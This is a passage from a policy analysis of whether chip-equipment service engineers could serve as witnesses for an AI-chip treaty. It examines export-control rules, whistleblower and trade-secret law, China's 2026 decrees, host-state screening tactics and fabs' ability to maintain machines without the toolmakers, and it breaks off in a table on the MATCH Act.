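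The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the rule's scope only on 28 October, in its *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2022). According to National Law Review, the rule applied to people who authorise or make deliveries or service the items. Clerical staff could keep working, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022), but US persons were still barred from giving almost any direct support for servicing. ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts* remarks that this guidance would have been useful earlier, since fabs had asked US persons to leave within days and it was unclear whether all of them had needed to.

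BIS has since exempted most toolmakers' engineers from this part of the rule. It amended the controls in its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and again later. The version in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, exempts people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in listed friendly countries, unless a company from China or another restricted country owns a majority of the employer. An American at ASML or Tokyo Electron is therefore exempt, but one at Mattson, which a Beijing company bought in 2016, may not be.

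Under the current text, an American who freelances for a company from a listed country needs no licence for that work, but needs one to do the same work for a company from elsewhere. A treaty law could likewise apply to freelancers job by job, depending on which company they are working for.

Another exemption covers US persons conducting intelligence operations for the American government. It exists for ordinary legal reasons, but a host state could cite it as a reason to suspect any American engineer of spying. Engineers who also reported to a treaty verifier would look even more suspicious.

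The 2022 rule is weaker evidence that a home state could make engineers talk. A ban on servicing only requires an engineer to stop work, and the employer can enforce it by cancelling a trip. Compliance is also fairly easy to check by finding out whether the engineer is at the fab. To enforce a duty to speak, the government has to find the engineer, ask the right questions and judge whether the answers are complete. Such a duty may also force the engineer to break the host state's law, whereas a host state is unlikely to prosecute a foreign engineer for leaving.

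### Dutch licences attach to machines

The Netherlands controls servicing mainly through the equipment. It began requiring export licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and later DUV machines in September 2023. In October, the United States began requiring its own licences for two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contain some American parts. According to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024), members of the Dutch parliament questioned this, and the Netherlands took over licensing of those two models in September 2024. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) confirmed that the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government.

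In April 2024 Washington was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines already in China that they had sold before the Dutch controls took effect, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). That August, van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would let some of ASML's servicing licences lapse. The foreign ministry then indicated that it was not planning extra restrictions. It clarified that ASML needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it has already sold, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. The proposed American MATCH Act would bar ASML from servicing any chip machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught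 between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

A Dutch licence depends on the part, software or technical knowledge that crosses the border, so the engineer's passport matters much less than under the American rule. This helps a verifier because ASML needs licences repeatedly, and a ministry that can refuse them can also attach conditions. It could license spare parts for a particular machine on condition that ASML report where an engineer fitted them and make that engineer available for interview. The Netherlands would not need authority over the Chinese engineer, because it could refuse the next shipment of parts if the engineer never turned up.

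For local hires, licence conditions look more promising than summonses because they would put pressure on the fab through the toolmaker. They would not help with machines that need no licence or that the owner can repair without the toolmaker. If a ministry refused too many licences, it would also end the service visits it wanted to learn about.

### Is a verifier someone an engineer may tell?

Trade-secret and whistleblower laws already let people disclose some confidential information. The exceptions differ in whom a person may tell and what about.

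| Law | Whom an engineer may tell | What the disclosure must concern | Does an international verifier qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | A federal, state or local official, or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law | Not directly |
| EU trade-secrets directive (2016) | No fixed list of recipients | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, disclosed to protect the public interest | Probably, but not for routine interviews |
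| EU whistleblower directive (2019) | The employer, a competent national authority or an EU body; the public in limited cases | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | No |

The American exception protects individuals, including contractors, from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. It also covers indirect disclosure, so an engineer could tell an American official, who might then inform the verifier. But the act does not mention claims for breach of contract, and a secret fab in China does not violate any law that an American official enforces unless Congress passes one that covers it.

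Engineers could face prosecution for speaking directly to the verifier if the verifier is the other treaty party. An AI treaty would presumably apply to American fabs too, and an engineer who described a customer's trade secrets to Chinese inspectors without authorisation might be accused of economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison under American law. Congress would need to exempt treaty interviews explicitly.

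The EU trade-secrets directive is the most favourable to disclosure of the three, because it does not restrict who may hear about wrongdoing. An engineer who told a verifier about an undeclared production line would have a good defence in a Dutch court, especially if the treaty made hiding the line illegal. The defence is poorly suited to routine interviews, because most would concern compliant fabs, and revealing a compliant fab's layout exposes no wrongdoing. For those interviews, the verifier would have to rely on another part of the directive, which makes a disclosure lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it, and the EU or a member state would first have to pass such a law.

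The EU whistleblower directive would probably not protect a field-service engineer who reported a secret fab in China, because it covers only breaches of EU law and the Chinese company running the fab has probably not committed one. The directive does protect freelancers and suppliers' staff, and it covers what people learn about other organisations through their work, so a fab that an engineer visits would count. EU legislators could fill the gap by putting the treaty's rules into EU law and adding them to the directive's scope, as they did with the AI Act. They would also have to name the verifier as a recipient of reports, because the directive provides for reports to authorities and disclosures to the public, and a confidential report to an international inspector is neither.

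The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* includes a whistleblower article that overrides non-disclosure clauses, which would solve much of this. But each state's courts would still have to apply the article, and it protects reports of violations rather than answers to routine questions.

### Names, incriminating answers and the place of the interview

Service records contain personal data if they name the engineer who made a visit. European data-protection law lets a company hand over such data when EU or national law obliges it to. Sending the data to an international organisation needs a further justification, such as safeguards for its use or an important public interest that the law recognises. Data protection would probably be the easiest obstacle to remove, because the company's regular reports could identify machines by serial number and engineers by code, and the verifier would need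 a name only when it wanted an interview.

Self-incrimination is harder to deal with. An engineer who has worked on an undeclared line may have broken export-control law, and the engineers who know most are the most likely to have done so. In the United States, witnesses may refuse to answer questions when the answers could help convict them. A prosecutor can overcome the refusal by having a court promise that nobody will use the answers against them, but the law provides for this only in proceedings before American courts, agencies or Congress. The European Court of Human Rights ruled similarly in 1996, in a case brought by Ernest Saunders, a British executive. Company inspectors had made him answer their questions, and the court held that prosecutors should not have used his answers at his trial.

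A treaty law could follow the same principle by requiring engineers to answer and barring prosecutors from using their answers. In the United States a corporation, unlike a person, has no right to refuse to incriminate itself, so a court could order it to produce its service records even if they showed it had broken the law.

No home state can promise that the host state won't prosecute. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that the danger of prosecution abroad did not entitle Aloyzas Balsys, an immigrant, to stay silent about his wartime past. It left open whether the answer might change if the United States and other countries were cooperating closely to prosecute the same crimes. An AI treaty that required all its parties to punish violations might create that situation, and an engineer's lawyer would probably argue that it did.

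The simplest place to interview engineers is their home state after an assignment, because national officials can compel attendance there and a court can settle disputes about secrecy. In the host state, the verifier would need that state's consent, even for an interview at an embassy, because embassy grounds remain part of the host state's territory. A video call might also require consent, since some governments regard remote questioning of a person in their country as taking evidence there. A third country could host voluntary interviews if it agreed, but it would have little reason to compel a visitor to answer.

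### The law a treaty would need

Each home state would need a statute that made the verifier's requests legally binding. It would probably be safest for a national authority to issue the summons and conduct the interview, with the verifier present and free to ask questions. The order would then come from a body recognised in existing contracts, and American prosecutors could use their existing power to prevent witnesses' answers from being used to prosecute them. This design would also avoid arguments about whether an international body can give orders to private citizens. But a government could protect its own companies by asking weak questions or none, as Pakistan protected Khan. The treaty should therefore give the verifier a right to demand an interview and to receive the full record.

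The statute would have to override confidentiality clauses, including those in site-access papers that engineers sign themselves, and suspend any duty to warn the customer. It should cover answers to ordinary questions about honest fabs as well as reports of violations. It should also limit what the verifier may do with the trade secrets it hears, or toolmakers and their customers would have a strong case against the arrangement. Engineers would need protection from dismissal and from the use of their answers in court, and toolmakers would need protection from damages claims. A home state can guarantee these protections only in its own courts. If a Chinese court ordered ASML's subsidiary to compensate a fab, a Dutch statute could at most let ASML recover the money from the fab's owner in the Netherlands, if the owner had assets there.

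The statute should apply to citizens, residents and people working under contract for a toolmaker. Licence conditions could extend it to some engineers the home state cannot summon. For a Chinese national who lives in China and works for a Chinese subsidiary, the treaty would also have to oblige China to permit the interview under its own law, and China would have to comply.

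## Could a host state forbid, screen or punish engineers who report?

China already has laws that it could use against an engineer who describes a Chinese fab to a foreign inspector, and it added several more in 2026. China is the most useful example because lawyers have examined its rules closely and most debate about chip controls concerns its fabs. Any host state, including the United States, could do most of the same things. A host may not need to prosecute anyone, because visiting engineers will have little to report if the fab keeps them in one room with an escort and no phone.

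### Gathering information about supply chains

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published two decrees that could affect toolmakers' engineers. Article 13 of Decree 834, which concerns supply-chain security, says authorities can act against anyone who violates Chinese laws or other state rules in collecting information about supply chains in China, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026).

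The decree does not define what counts as collecting information. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026), warns that this could include on-site inspections and mapping production capacity. It also sees a risk in sending supply-chain data from China to a parent company's servers abroad without explicit permission. A toolmaker's Chinese subsidiary may do something similar whenever it files a visit report with headquarters.

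Others expect narrower enforcement. The law firm Debevoise, in *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), thinks Article 13 repeats bans in older laws and probably doesn't reach the ordinary questions companies ask each other in a business deal. Huld (2026), in *China's New Supply Chain Security Regulations*, suggests the authorities may target only a few multinationals that lobby foreign governments to act against China.

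An engineer who repairs a machine and remembers where it stood has probably not broken Article 13. One who arrived with a verifier's list of things to look for would be at greater legal risk. *There's value in supply-chain knowledge. China wants to control it*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, argues that China's older laws dealt mainly with what people collected, while Article 13 lets officials ask why they collected it. A verifier could reduce the risk by giving engineers no tasks before a visit and asking afterwards only about what they saw during their work.

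If China joined the treaty and changed its own rules to permit the reports, Article 13 would no longer apply to them, because it covers only collection that breaks some other rule. If China stayed out, the verifier could become a target too. Article 14 allows China to retaliate against states and international organisations that impose discriminatory restrictions on it in breach of international law, and China might well say that a chip treaty it had rejected imposed such restrictions.

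Article 15 complicates the use of licence conditions, which looked like the most promising way for a home state to reach local hires. It lets China penalise foreign companies that interrupt normal transactions with Chinese customers and so threaten supply-chain security. If the Netherlands withheld spare parts until an engineer attended an interview, ASML would be interrupting a transaction. China could then restrict ASML's trade or cancel its foreign employees' right to work there.

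### Complying with foreign orders

Decree 835 lets China's Ministry of Justice declare that a foreign state's measure improperly extends that state's jurisdiction beyond its borders. Nobody may then carry out the measure or help with it, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026). The ministry considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a proper connection with the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its companies. It could at least find such harm in a Dutch law that made ASML's Chinese subsidiary report on a fab in Shanghai.

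The ministry has used this power twice, both times against European Union investigations into foreign subsidies. The first investigation concerned Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the second concerned the online retailer JD.com. The law firm CMS notes in *State Council Decree 835* (2026) that in the JD.com case the ministry objected to demands for extensive information about activities inside China, not to the EU's right to examine the company. A verifier would want much the same information from a toolmaker. The decree refers to foreign states, but the ministry has used this power against the EU, which is not a state, so an international body might not be exempt.

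China can add foreigners to a Malicious Entity List if they help carry out a measure it has banned. It can then deport them, freeze their assets in China and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. A fab that was harmed could also sue for damages in a Chinese court. When the ministry made its second declaration in August, CMS knew of no one yet on the list.

A company can ask for permission to comply with a banned measure, but Debevoise reads the decree as offering this only to Chinese citizens and organisations. On that reading, ASML's Chinese subsidiary could apply, but a visiting Dutch engineer would have to obey the ban without being able to ask for an exemption. In May, China used an older set of rules to forbid compliance with American sanctions on five oil refineries, and that order covered foreign nationals in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions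 and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

If China had joined the treaty, the ministry would find it hard to call an agreed interview a violation of international law. But the JD.com case suggests that China could obstruct a verifier without leaving the treaty, by accepting interviews in principle and declaring particular questions excessive.

### Secrets, data and the right to leave

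Older laws carry heavier penalties. Under China's criminal code, a person who illegally gives state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally faces five to ten years in prison, and more in serious cases.

| Chinese law | Would an engineer's report fall under it? | Would a treaty that China had joined change that? |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Probably, if officials linked the fab to national security | Yes for agreed disclosures, though officials could accuse the engineer of going beyond them |
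| State-secrets law (revised 2024) | Yes, if officials treat details of the fab as secret | Only if China exempted treaty reports |
| Criminal code, on trade secrets passed abroad | Yes, if the report revealed a secret layout or process | Yes, if Chinese law authorised the disclosure |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Visit reports, notes and photographs might; memories probably not, because the law defines data as recorded information | Yes, since the law lets officials handle foreign requests under treaties |
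| Decree 841 on exit and entry (2026) | Possibly, if a Chinese engineer revealed controlled technology | Only if China also agreed to let witnesses travel |

If China joined the treaty, its legislature would still have to write the exemptions into each law. Under international law, a state can't excuse a breach by citing its own statutes, but a Chinese court would try the engineer under those statutes, and China's constitution does not settle whether treaties override them.

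China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Home-state officials have the clearest power to summon an engineer, but China could classify them as law enforcement more easily than it could an international inspector.

Engineers may not know in advance which facts are secret. The US State Department's travel advice, *China* (2026), warns that Chinese officials can treat a wide range of documents and data as state secrets, even retroactively.

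Exit bans could prevent the safest plan, which is to interview engineers after they get home. Under Decree 841, in force since September, the commerce ministry and other authorities can stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who advise companies on the decree, tell them to consider whether even a conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad. They also say officials can't ban people from leaving merely because of their job or employer, and must normally give reasons in writing. The bans have no fixed time limit, according to DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation*.

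China can also keep foreigners from leaving if it suspects them of spying. The State Department reports that officials have told some Americans they could go home only if they gave certain testimony, even when the Americans protested that it would be false. A host could use the same pressure to make an engineer sign a statement that they had seen nothing unusual, so a verifier should give little weight to any statement an engineer signed before leaving.

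These warnings come from a rival government. American agencies issued another on 30 November, about six Chinese decrees that included 834, 835 and 841 (Stan, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, 2026). China's commerce ministry rejected it the next day (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms*, 2026). Debevoise notes that China has used its earlier powers of retaliation fairly rarely. But the American agencies said that China had already restricted travel by AI executives and their families (China Money Network, *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns*, 2026). Engineers who know about a secret AI chip fab would be an obvious group to add to those restrictions.

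### The United States as a host

An engineer who reported on a fab in Arizona could also face prosecution. Besides its law on economic espionage, the United States has a law under which anyone who acts there at a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general can be imprisoned for up to ten years. That law might apply to an engineer who collected information for Chinese verifiers. American export rules also treat telling a foreign national about controlled technology as an export, even if the conversation takes place in the United States.

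A host state might need only immigration law to keep out engineers who report. In September 2025 American officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery factory under construction in Georgia, many of whom had come to install equipment. The dispute was about visas rather than secrets, but it emptied the site of foreign specialists within a day. A government could use the same rules more selectively to keep witnesses out of a fab.

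### Keeping engineers from seeing anything

A host can refuse a visa without giving a reason. One refusal is weak evidence of screening, but several might be stronger evidence. If a host normally refuses 5% of toolmakers' engineers, each independently of the others, the chance that it would refuse at least four out of 20 bound for the same fab is less than 2%. Toolmakers know which of their applications failed, so a verifier could ask them for the figures. A diplomatic quarrel could also produce a run of refusals, but it would probably affect engineers going to other fabs too.

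ASML's contract with Akoustis suggests that fabs already escort service engineers. An escort can stop an engineer from wandering and tell the fab's security staff what the engineer looked at. But the engineer can still identify the machine under repair.

Confining each engineer to one bay makes it much harder to count machines. A verifier could still add up the accounts of engineers from different bays, as long as each machine had been serviced by someone willing to talk. An owner with one machine to hide would give it to one or two trusted people and let the others move around fairly freely.

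Many fabs forbid phones and cameras to protect their secrets. A stricter fab might make engineers use its laptops and leave their notes behind. The engineers would then have to report dates and serial numbers from memory, and few people can recall a long serial number after six months. The verifier would need to interview them soon after the visit and use the toolmaker's parts orders to fill in what they had forgotten.

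A host state's most effective restriction may be to get toolmakers to hire engineers locally. This also looks the most innocent, because local engineers speak the language, cost less to send and can reach a broken machine within hours. But they remain where the host can punish them for reporting. The host could encourage local hiring without ordering it, by delaying visas. If visas for foreigners took three months, customers with broken machines would soon ask for local staff. The host could also try to do without the toolmaker's engineers altogether.

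Honest fabs use all these measures, so a verifier can't treat them as signs of cheating. A change in the rules would be more informative. If a fab had let foreign engineers into every bay for ten years and closed two bays soon after the treaty took effect, the verifier would have a good reason to ask about those two. The verifier should therefore collect each fab's access rules at the start and have toolmakers report later changes.

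### The claim that ASML offered to spy

A host would be stricter if it thought a toolmaker was working for a foreign government. In November 2025 two Bloomberg journalists, Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc, published a Dutch book about ASML. According to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, the book claims that ASML offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" in China. ASML supposedly made the offer in 2023, after it had sold China more DUV machines than an informal agreement allowed. Under the alleged offer, ASML would have kept servicing its Chinese customers and told the United States about them.

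ASML called any mention of such an offer "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". It had told the journalists Baazil and Koc in writing, before they published *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (2025), that statements in the book were highly inaccurate. They write that they spoke to more than a hundred people, whom they mostly don't name, and that every important revelation rests on several sources. A commentator in Bits&Chips dismissed the related story about the broken agreement as thinly sourced. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the people who might confirm the offer are anonymous.

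A Chinese security official has reason to assign ASML's engineers an extra escort even if he thinks the story is probably false, because an escort takes little effort and an informer inside an advanced fab could do great damage. ASML can't remove the suspicion by denying the story, since a company with a secret arrangement would issue the same denial. Its engineers would face the extra restrictions at the fab even if none of them knew about an offer by management.

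Baazil and Koc also report that ASML employees told Dutch officials the company could remotely shut down its machines if China invaded Taiwan. An owner who believed this would have reason to cut the machines' outside connections and inspect any software that engineers brought in. The toolmaker would then lose remote data as well as access.

### Engineers in Moscow, a salesman in Tehran

Metropolitan-Vickers, a British electrical company, supplied turbines to Soviet power stations in the 1920s and 1930s, and its engineers lived in the country to install and maintain them. In March 1933 the secret police arrested six of them. At a trial in Moscow the next month, prosecutors accused them of spying, sabotage and bribery. The spying charge was easier to present because the engineers' ordinary work took them between power stations and gave them detailed knowledge of the industries that used the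 electricity. One of them, Leslie Thornton, had signed a confession in custody that named more than two dozen colleagues as spies, but he withdrew it in court.

The judges sentenced Thornton to three years in prison and William MacDonald to two, expelled three of the others and acquitted the sixth. Britain banned most imports from the Soviet Union in response, and the Soviet government released the two prisoners on 1 July. The Soviet citizens tried with them, including the company's secretary Anna Kutuzova, had no foreign government to bargain for them, and three received ten-year sentences.

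Hans Bühler sold encryption machines for the Swiss company Crypto AG. Iranian officials arrested him in Tehran in March 1992, held him for about nine months and interrogated him on suspicion that he was a spy and the machines were rigged. Crypto AG paid about a million dollars for his release, then dismissed him and asked him to pay the money back. In 2020 The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. Bühler had not known that many of its machines were in fact rigged.

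Iran was thus right to suspect the company but wrong to suspect the man. This is an uncomfortable precedent for toolmakers' engineers, because even honest ones could be punished for what their employer might be doing. A verifier could not reassure the host, since it would also have no way of knowing about a secret arrangement.

### Would an open duty make engineers safer?

Unlike the Soviet Union and Iran, a host state under an AI treaty would have agreed that a supplier's staff could report on what they saw, and would know which questions the engineers had to answer. Several of the Chinese laws punish only illegal disclosures, so the host's consent could matter a great deal in court. If every engineer had to answer the same questions after every assignment, officials would also have less reason to single one out as disloyal. Officials could receive a copy of the routine answers and check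 that nobody had disclosed more than the treaty allowed.

The duty to be interviewed could increase the danger to an engineer who had seen a violation. Kumagai chose when to write to CoCom, but an engineer with a scheduled interview can't choose the timing. The host might know the date and could bar the engineer from leaving the country before then.

An open duty to report could also give spies cover, because an intelligence service might recruit an engineer who already had a legitimate reason to remember a fab's layout. The treaty could forbid the verifier from sharing interviews with intelligence agencies, but if the verifier was the other treaty party, the host would have little reason to believe it obeyed.

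A publicly known duty to report would probably make most engineers safer if the host had joined the treaty and changed its criminal law, because most of them would have nothing embarrassing to report. If the host had not joined, the duty would make them less safe. Every engineer from a toolmaker under the duty would arrive as a declared informant, and if the host were China, it would have good grounds under its own law to use Decree 835. A home state that wanted its engineers to keep their access should not impose the duty alone.

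The few engineers who saw something illegal would need more than a general promise of protection. The verifier could wait until the whole visiting team had left the country before acting on what one member said, and could ask to inspect several bays so that the host couldn't work out who had talked. However, the owner might use the delay to move the machines.

None of this would help local hires, who stay in the country after the job is finished. Unless the treaty gave them and their families a safe way out, it might be kinder not to ask them about suspected violations. The verifier would then have to rely on foreign colleagues who had worked on the same machines, and on any service records the toolmaker held abroad.

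## Can a fab run without the toolmaker's engineers?

If a fab can maintain its own machines, the host state doesn't need visa rules or escorts to keep foreign witnesses out, because the fab can stop calling the toolmaker. The evidence suggests that an established fab with DUV machines can do this for years, with some loss of output. A fab that is still installing its machines would struggle, and a fab with EUV machines probably couldn't do it.

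### Which jobs need the toolmaker

A fab's own technicians can usually do routine work, such as cleaning, replacing filters and swapping worn parts for spares. Large fabs already train people for this, because a broken machine costs them money while they wait for a visiting engineer.

Calibration is harder without the toolmaker. A DUV machine has to place each layer of an advanced chip within a few nanometres of the layer below. After someone replaces a position sensor or a lens element, an engineer has to realign the machine with reference equipment and software that the toolmaker usually keeps to itself. Simpler repairs can also stall if the toolmaker has locked its diagnostic programs behind a password or a licence, because technicians may see an error code but be unable to run the test that would identify the failing part.

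Some parts have only one or two makers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the MATCH Act, lists components that American agencies would have to assess as possible chokepoints. The list includes DUV light sources, optics, lasers, certain radio-frequency power generators, and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer flat during processing.

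The table is a rough guide to who can do what, which varies with the tool model and with how much the toolmaker has taught its customer.

| Work | Fab's own technicians | Independent engineers | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, filters, seals | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Swapping worn parts | Usually | Usually | The part |
| Finding an unusual fault | Sometimes | Often, on older models | Diagnostic software, records of similar faults |
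| Realigning optics or wafer stages | Rarely | Sometimes, on older models | Reference equipment and software |
| Upgrades | Rarely | Sometimes, with second-hand parts | Licences, parts that match |
| Major EUV repairs | Only with ASML's help | Probably not | Parts and training that only ASML supplies |

EUV machines depend heavily on the toolmaker's engineers because they make their light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. The tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and someone has to clean or replace it. A state that hosts EUV fabs, such as Taiwan or the United States, would therefore find it very hard to remove ASML's engineers without losing its most advanced chips. China has more freedom to remove them because it has no known EUV machines from ASML.

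### How long would the machines last?

Published estimates are hard to reconcile. The American Enterprise Institute says advanced DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which suggests that trouble would start within a year. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that some machines in China might stop working as early as 2025 without ASML's servicing.

Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, however, expects Chinese fabs to keep running without ASML's engineers. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) reports what he said at a Semafor event in November, where he shared the stage with an American under secretary of state. Fouquet guaranteed that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, somebody else would immediately service the machines under another brand. He said this had already happened to some other toolmakers' machines, and that the fabs using them were still running.

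The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. A maintenance interval shows how often a machine needs attention, but not who can provide it. A machine can also keep running for a long time while it slows down and spoils more wafers. Both sides also have a motive, since the American Enterprise Institute report argues for tighter controls and ASML wants to keep earning money from service.

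With invented numbers, it is easy to see why a fleet of machines might shrink slowly instead of stopping. Suppose a fab has 40 lithography machines, and that every year 15% of those still running develop a fault that needs a part only the toolmaker makes. With no spares, the number running after five years would be

40 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 18.

But technicians can take parts from a dead machine. If they strip one machine to repair three others, the fab loses only a quarter as many each year, or 3.75%, and after five years it still has

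40 × 0.9625⁵ ≈ 33.

A stock of spare parts would delay even that decline. So whether the fab loses about a sixth of its machines or more than half depends on how well its technicians can reuse parts. Outsiders would have trouble finding that out once the toolmaker's engineers had left.

### Fabs that lost their engineers

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese maker of memory chips, did worst. The United States put the company on its trade blacklist in October 2018, and engineers from American toolmakers left its new fab within days, before they had finished preparing the machines for volume production. Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, also suspended its help, and in early 2019 the Financial Times reported that the fab was about to stop production.

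YMTC was in a much stronger position when Lam and KLA withdrew their staff in October 2022, because its fab in Wuhan was already making flash memory in volume. The United States blacklisted YMTC that December, and the company reportedly cut about a tenth of its workforce in early 2023. It stayed in the market for 3D NAND, its main product, although TrendForce had predicted that it might leave by 2024. Later in 2023 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they work, found a YMTC chip in a consumer drive and called it the most advanced 3D NAND it had seen on the market. By early 2025 TechInsights had found a denser successor.

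These discoveries show what YMTC could make, but not how many chips it made or how many it had to throw away. The company had installed and tuned many of its machines before the Americans left. It also kept some foreign help, because the American rule did not stop Japanese and European toolmakers from sending staff who weren't US persons. YMTC is therefore good evidence that a running fab can survive losing some of its toolmakers' engineers, but weaker evidence that it could survive losing all of them.

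SMIC's advanced fabs lost American support under the same rule, but by August 2023 the company was making a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone. In May 2025 its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that a problem during annual maintenance and the performance of newly installed machines had lowered yields. He did not blame the absence of foreign engineers, and fabs with full support also have maintenance problems. Still, one would expect such problems at a fab that had lost some of its most experienced help.

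Somebody was evidently keeping decades-old ASML machines running in Russia in 2023, despite sanctions. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that year that Russian companies were still getting spare parts for them through middlemen. The machines were of little use for AI chips.

The Jinhua and YMTC cases suggest that a fab needs outside engineers most while it is installing its machines and raising production. A state that wanted to hide a production line could let the toolmaker's engineers in for those months and then stop calling them. A verifier would do best to interview the engineers soon after the installation, because they might never see the line again.

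### Second-hand parts and hired engineers

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs had upgraded older ASML DUV machines to make more advanced chips. The fabs had bought parts such as wafer stages and sensors second-hand, and engineers from independent firms had fitted them. The upgrades helped the machines line up successive layers more accurately.

After such an upgrade, ASML's list would still describe the machine as it was when ASML last worked on it, so a verifier relying on the list would underestimate what the fab could make.

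The independent engineers would be valuable witnesses, but a law that covered only toolmakers' staff would miss them. Home states could extend the duty to independent service firms and parts brokers on their territory, but could do little about a repair firm based in the host state.

Competing toolmakers might also step in. 驱动之家's *ASML总裁急了* (2026), a Chinese account of Fouquet's remarks, says that Nikon, Canon and Chinese companies can all repair DUV machines, and that Nikon is courting Chinese customers for second-hand machines and refurbished parts. This probably overstates how easily they could replace ASML, because building DUV machines doesn't give a company ASML's drawings or software. But if Nikon's engineers took over some of the work, the verifier would lose Dutch witnesses and gain Japanese ones, whom Japan could require to talk.

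ASML's sales suggest that Chinese fabs have been buying machines before they need them. China's share of the company's revenue once reached 41%, according to 驱动之家. It was 33% in 2025, and forecasters expect about 20% for 2026, according to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026). Customers who fear new restrictions have good reason to order early, but the rise and fall may also reflect Chinese chipmakers' expansion in those years and growing demand from other countries since. American lawmakers evidently believe China is stockpiling, because every published version of the MATCH Act requires officials who extend its deadline to consider that China might use the extra time to "further stockpile" machines.

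### Machines whose makers answer to the host

A fab that buys Chinese machines gets Chinese service engineers with them. In January 2026, TrendForce relayed an estimate that domestic machines made up about 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. The share was over 40% in etching and deposition. Reuters had reported a few weeks before that the Chinese government was telling chipmakers to use domestic machines for at least half of any new capacity. YMTC was reportedly preparing a trial line with only Chinese machines.

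These shares are weak evidence of quality, since a fab may buy a domestic machine because the government insists. Patel and colleagues describe side-by-side experiments that suggest Chinese fabs want to know how far the domestic machines fall short.

Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography. According to 快科技, an immersion DUV machine from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), meant for 28-nanometre chips, passed its acceptance tests in 2025 and went into volume production in 2026. Rahmoune (2026), in *ASML en danger ?*, reports only that a Chinese state company had begun assembling DUV machines by July and aimed to deliver the first ones that year. "Volume production" also seems generous given that Gilli and colleagues expected five deliveries in 2026, compared with ASML's 300 new machines in 2025.

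If China's etching, deposition and measuring machines improve faster than its lithography machines, ASML's engineers could become the last outside witnesses in many Chinese fabs. A verifier would then have only ASML's count of lithography machines, with no accounts from Lam or KLA engineers to compare it with.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

China's prototype EUV machine is a reason to worry about former engineers as well as current ones. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had finished the prototype early that year, and that it could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

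A year before the Reuters report, Fouquet said the ban on selling EUV machines to China would leave its chip industry 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* (2024). The prototype shows that engineers who leave ASML can take some of their knowledge with them, though it doesn't prove him wrong. Reuters reported that the former ASML staff on the project included recently retired engineers and scientists born in China.

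People like these could also help to service DUV machines, and they know what a verifier would ask. Home states could try to require former staff to give interviews for some years after they leave a toolmaker. That requirement would be hard to enforce against anyone who had moved permanently to the host state, as the case of Harry Blackmer in Paris suggests.

### What the MATCH Act would forbid

The MATCH Act would make it much harder for toolmakers' engineers to enter advanced Chinese fabs. Eleven members of the U.S. House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced it in April 2026 as the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Its opening findings name chipmakers such as SMIC, YMTC and Huawei, and Chinese toolmakers such as SMEE and NAURA.

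Under the bill, American agencies first list the most important machines and fabs. They then ask allied governments to require licences for selling those machines anywhere in China, and for selling to or servicing the listed fabs. If an ally has not complied by the deadline, the United States applies its own controls to that ally's machines. These controls could cover any machine with even a trace of American content or a chip designed or made with American technology, which includes practically every modern chipmaking machine. The United States could also restrict American parts that foreign machines need, such as the DUV light sources that ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in California.

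The servicing rules became less strict during 2026. The December column is based on press reports because Congress had not yet published the final text.

| | April bill | June amendment | December reports |
|---|---|---|---|
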